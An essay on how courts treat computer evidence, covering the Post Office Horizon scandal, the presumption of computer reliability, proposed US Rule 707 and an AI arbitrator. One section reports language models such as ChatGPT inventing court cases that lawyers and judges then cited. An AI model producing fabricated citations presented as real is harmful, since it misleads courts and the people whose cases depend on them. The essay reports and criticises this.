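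According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon's figures. The public inquiry later reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

### Twenty-five years to a remedy

The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and Alan Bates, who had lost his own branch, organised a campaign. In 2013 investigators hired by the Post Office reported that two faults had affected 76 branches. The same month, a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. Jenkins later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting but did not give the barrister's advice to the people it had already convicted.

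Bates and 554 others sued. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon's faults could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. He compared the Post Office's defence of the system to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but by January 2024 courts had overturned fewer than 100 in total. That month a television drama about Bates turned the scandal into a national political issue.

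The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May 2024 and quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once, without anyone having to examine each case. It covered offences such as theft and false accounting at branches that used Horizon, if the Post Office or public prosecutors had brought the case. It excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered. Scotland passed its own act soon afterwards.

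Ministers admitted that the act would probably clear some guilty people. But acting quickly was surely still right, because many of the convicted were old and some had died waiting.

### Why the trials didn't catch it

Each trial had a defence lawyer, a standard of proof and a right of appeal, but all of these depended on information that the Post Office controlled. A jury couldn't consider a fault that nobody had mentioned, and many cases never reached a jury because the defendant pleaded guilty. Nor did people take the number of cases as a warning, partly because the helpline told some callers that nobody else was having problems.

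The presumption also misleads when people apply it to unusual cases, because a computer's usual reliability is poor evidence about the few cases where something has gone wrong. Suppose that in one year, 20 sub-postmasters in a network of 12,000 branches steal large sums, and the software wrongly reports a large shortfall at 12 other branches. The software has worked properly at 99.9% of branches, yet 12 of the 32 people facing a large shortfall, or 38%, are innocent.

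The repeal of the old statute is only partly to blame. Even under it, a witness who knew little about computers could sometimes satisfy the court. In 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. A Fujitsu employee could probably have vouched for Horizon in the same way, so bringing back the old requirement would have helped only if prosecutors also had to disclose the faults they knew about.

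### The presumption after Horizon

The government took evidence about the presumption from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the presumption. Prosecutors would have had to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that the relevant hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

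Ministers had resisted similar proposals in 2024, arguing that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. If it is so pervasive, Baroness Kidron replied, "how can we allow it to remain above the law?" (Parallel Parliament). Both have a point. Making prosecutors prove that every phone and till worked would delay thousands of trials in which nobody doubts the records. But a duty that applied only when the defence disputed an important output would avoid most of that delay.

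In March a minister called a revised amendment "extremely important", but the government chose to pursue changes to court procedure instead. One peer complained that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) show that on 1 May its members approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers, but worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, took effect in October without changing the rules on hearsay, where such a reform would naturally belong. The presumption still appears to be in force.

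The Post Office has been contesting an appeal over Capture, the system some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, who helped expose its faults, told the House of Lords that there were fewer than 30 Capture convictions. The first to reach the Court of Appeal concerns a woman who has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that an influential group told the Post Office in June that there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

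### Proposed Rule 707

American courts test expert witnesses more strictly than other witnesses. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on enough data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. A lawyer might want to prove a car's speed with software that estimates it from a video. An expert who used the software would have to pass this test, but the lawyer might avoid it by submitting the software's report without an expert.

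Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). It would cover only output that would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a witness presented it, and would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (quoted in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*), which illustrates why some rule might be necessary. Bellin thinks the existing rules deal well enough with forgeries and with experts who use AI. The title of his article indicates that he would use hearsay law to fill the gap.

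The proposed rule had many critics. According to Williams's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a pro-business legal group, warned in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. In its formal comment, WLF added that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes an ordinary computer printout. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objected that judges would have to translate standards written for human experts into "the world of machines, models and algorithms".

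Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", a term that would not cover a printed email. She answered the complaint that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts by saying that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the existing law, but an official route for evidence without an expert might still make the practice more common. That would be a loss, because a lawyer can at least question an expert. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit whose use of ChatGPT to help write his report backfired.

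The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for the time being and promised further study of a revised version. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes plans for an October symposium on whether the rule was needed and a separate one on deepfakes. Rule 707 is still a draft, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by the autumn officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

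### Cases that never happened

Lawyers also bring machine output into court in their own arguments. Language models can invent a court case with a plausible name, date and quotation. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public list of court cases involving such inventions, which had passed 500 entries by November 2025. Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* lists the misuse of AI among the main topics at a 2026 meeting of judicial leaders.

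Most courts have responded with fines, orders to pay the other side's costs, or referrals to professional regulators. Some require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who cite false cases could face contempt proceedings and, in the worst instances, a criminal investigation.

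Outsiders had no way to inspect Horizon, whereas anyone with a legal database can expose an invented case in a few minutes, provided they check. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on cases that did not exist. An appeals court threw it out in June 2025. The same year, two federal judges withdrew published rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. The judges later explained that members of their staff had used AI to draft the rulings.

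### An AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties are willing to settle on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summary before the system drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs the final award.

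Letting the parties correct the summary is a sensible way to check that the system has represented the dispute accurately, much like asking an author whether a formal theorem matches the one they intended. The arbitrator's review is harder to assess. An arbitrator who reads a fluent draft after the system has organised all the evidence may not notice what the draft leaves out. American courts can set aside an award for fraud or bias but seldom for a mistake about the facts, so this review may be the last chance to catch one. The association could test the review by putting known errors into practice drafts, as medical journals have done with their referees, and publishing how many the arbitrators find.
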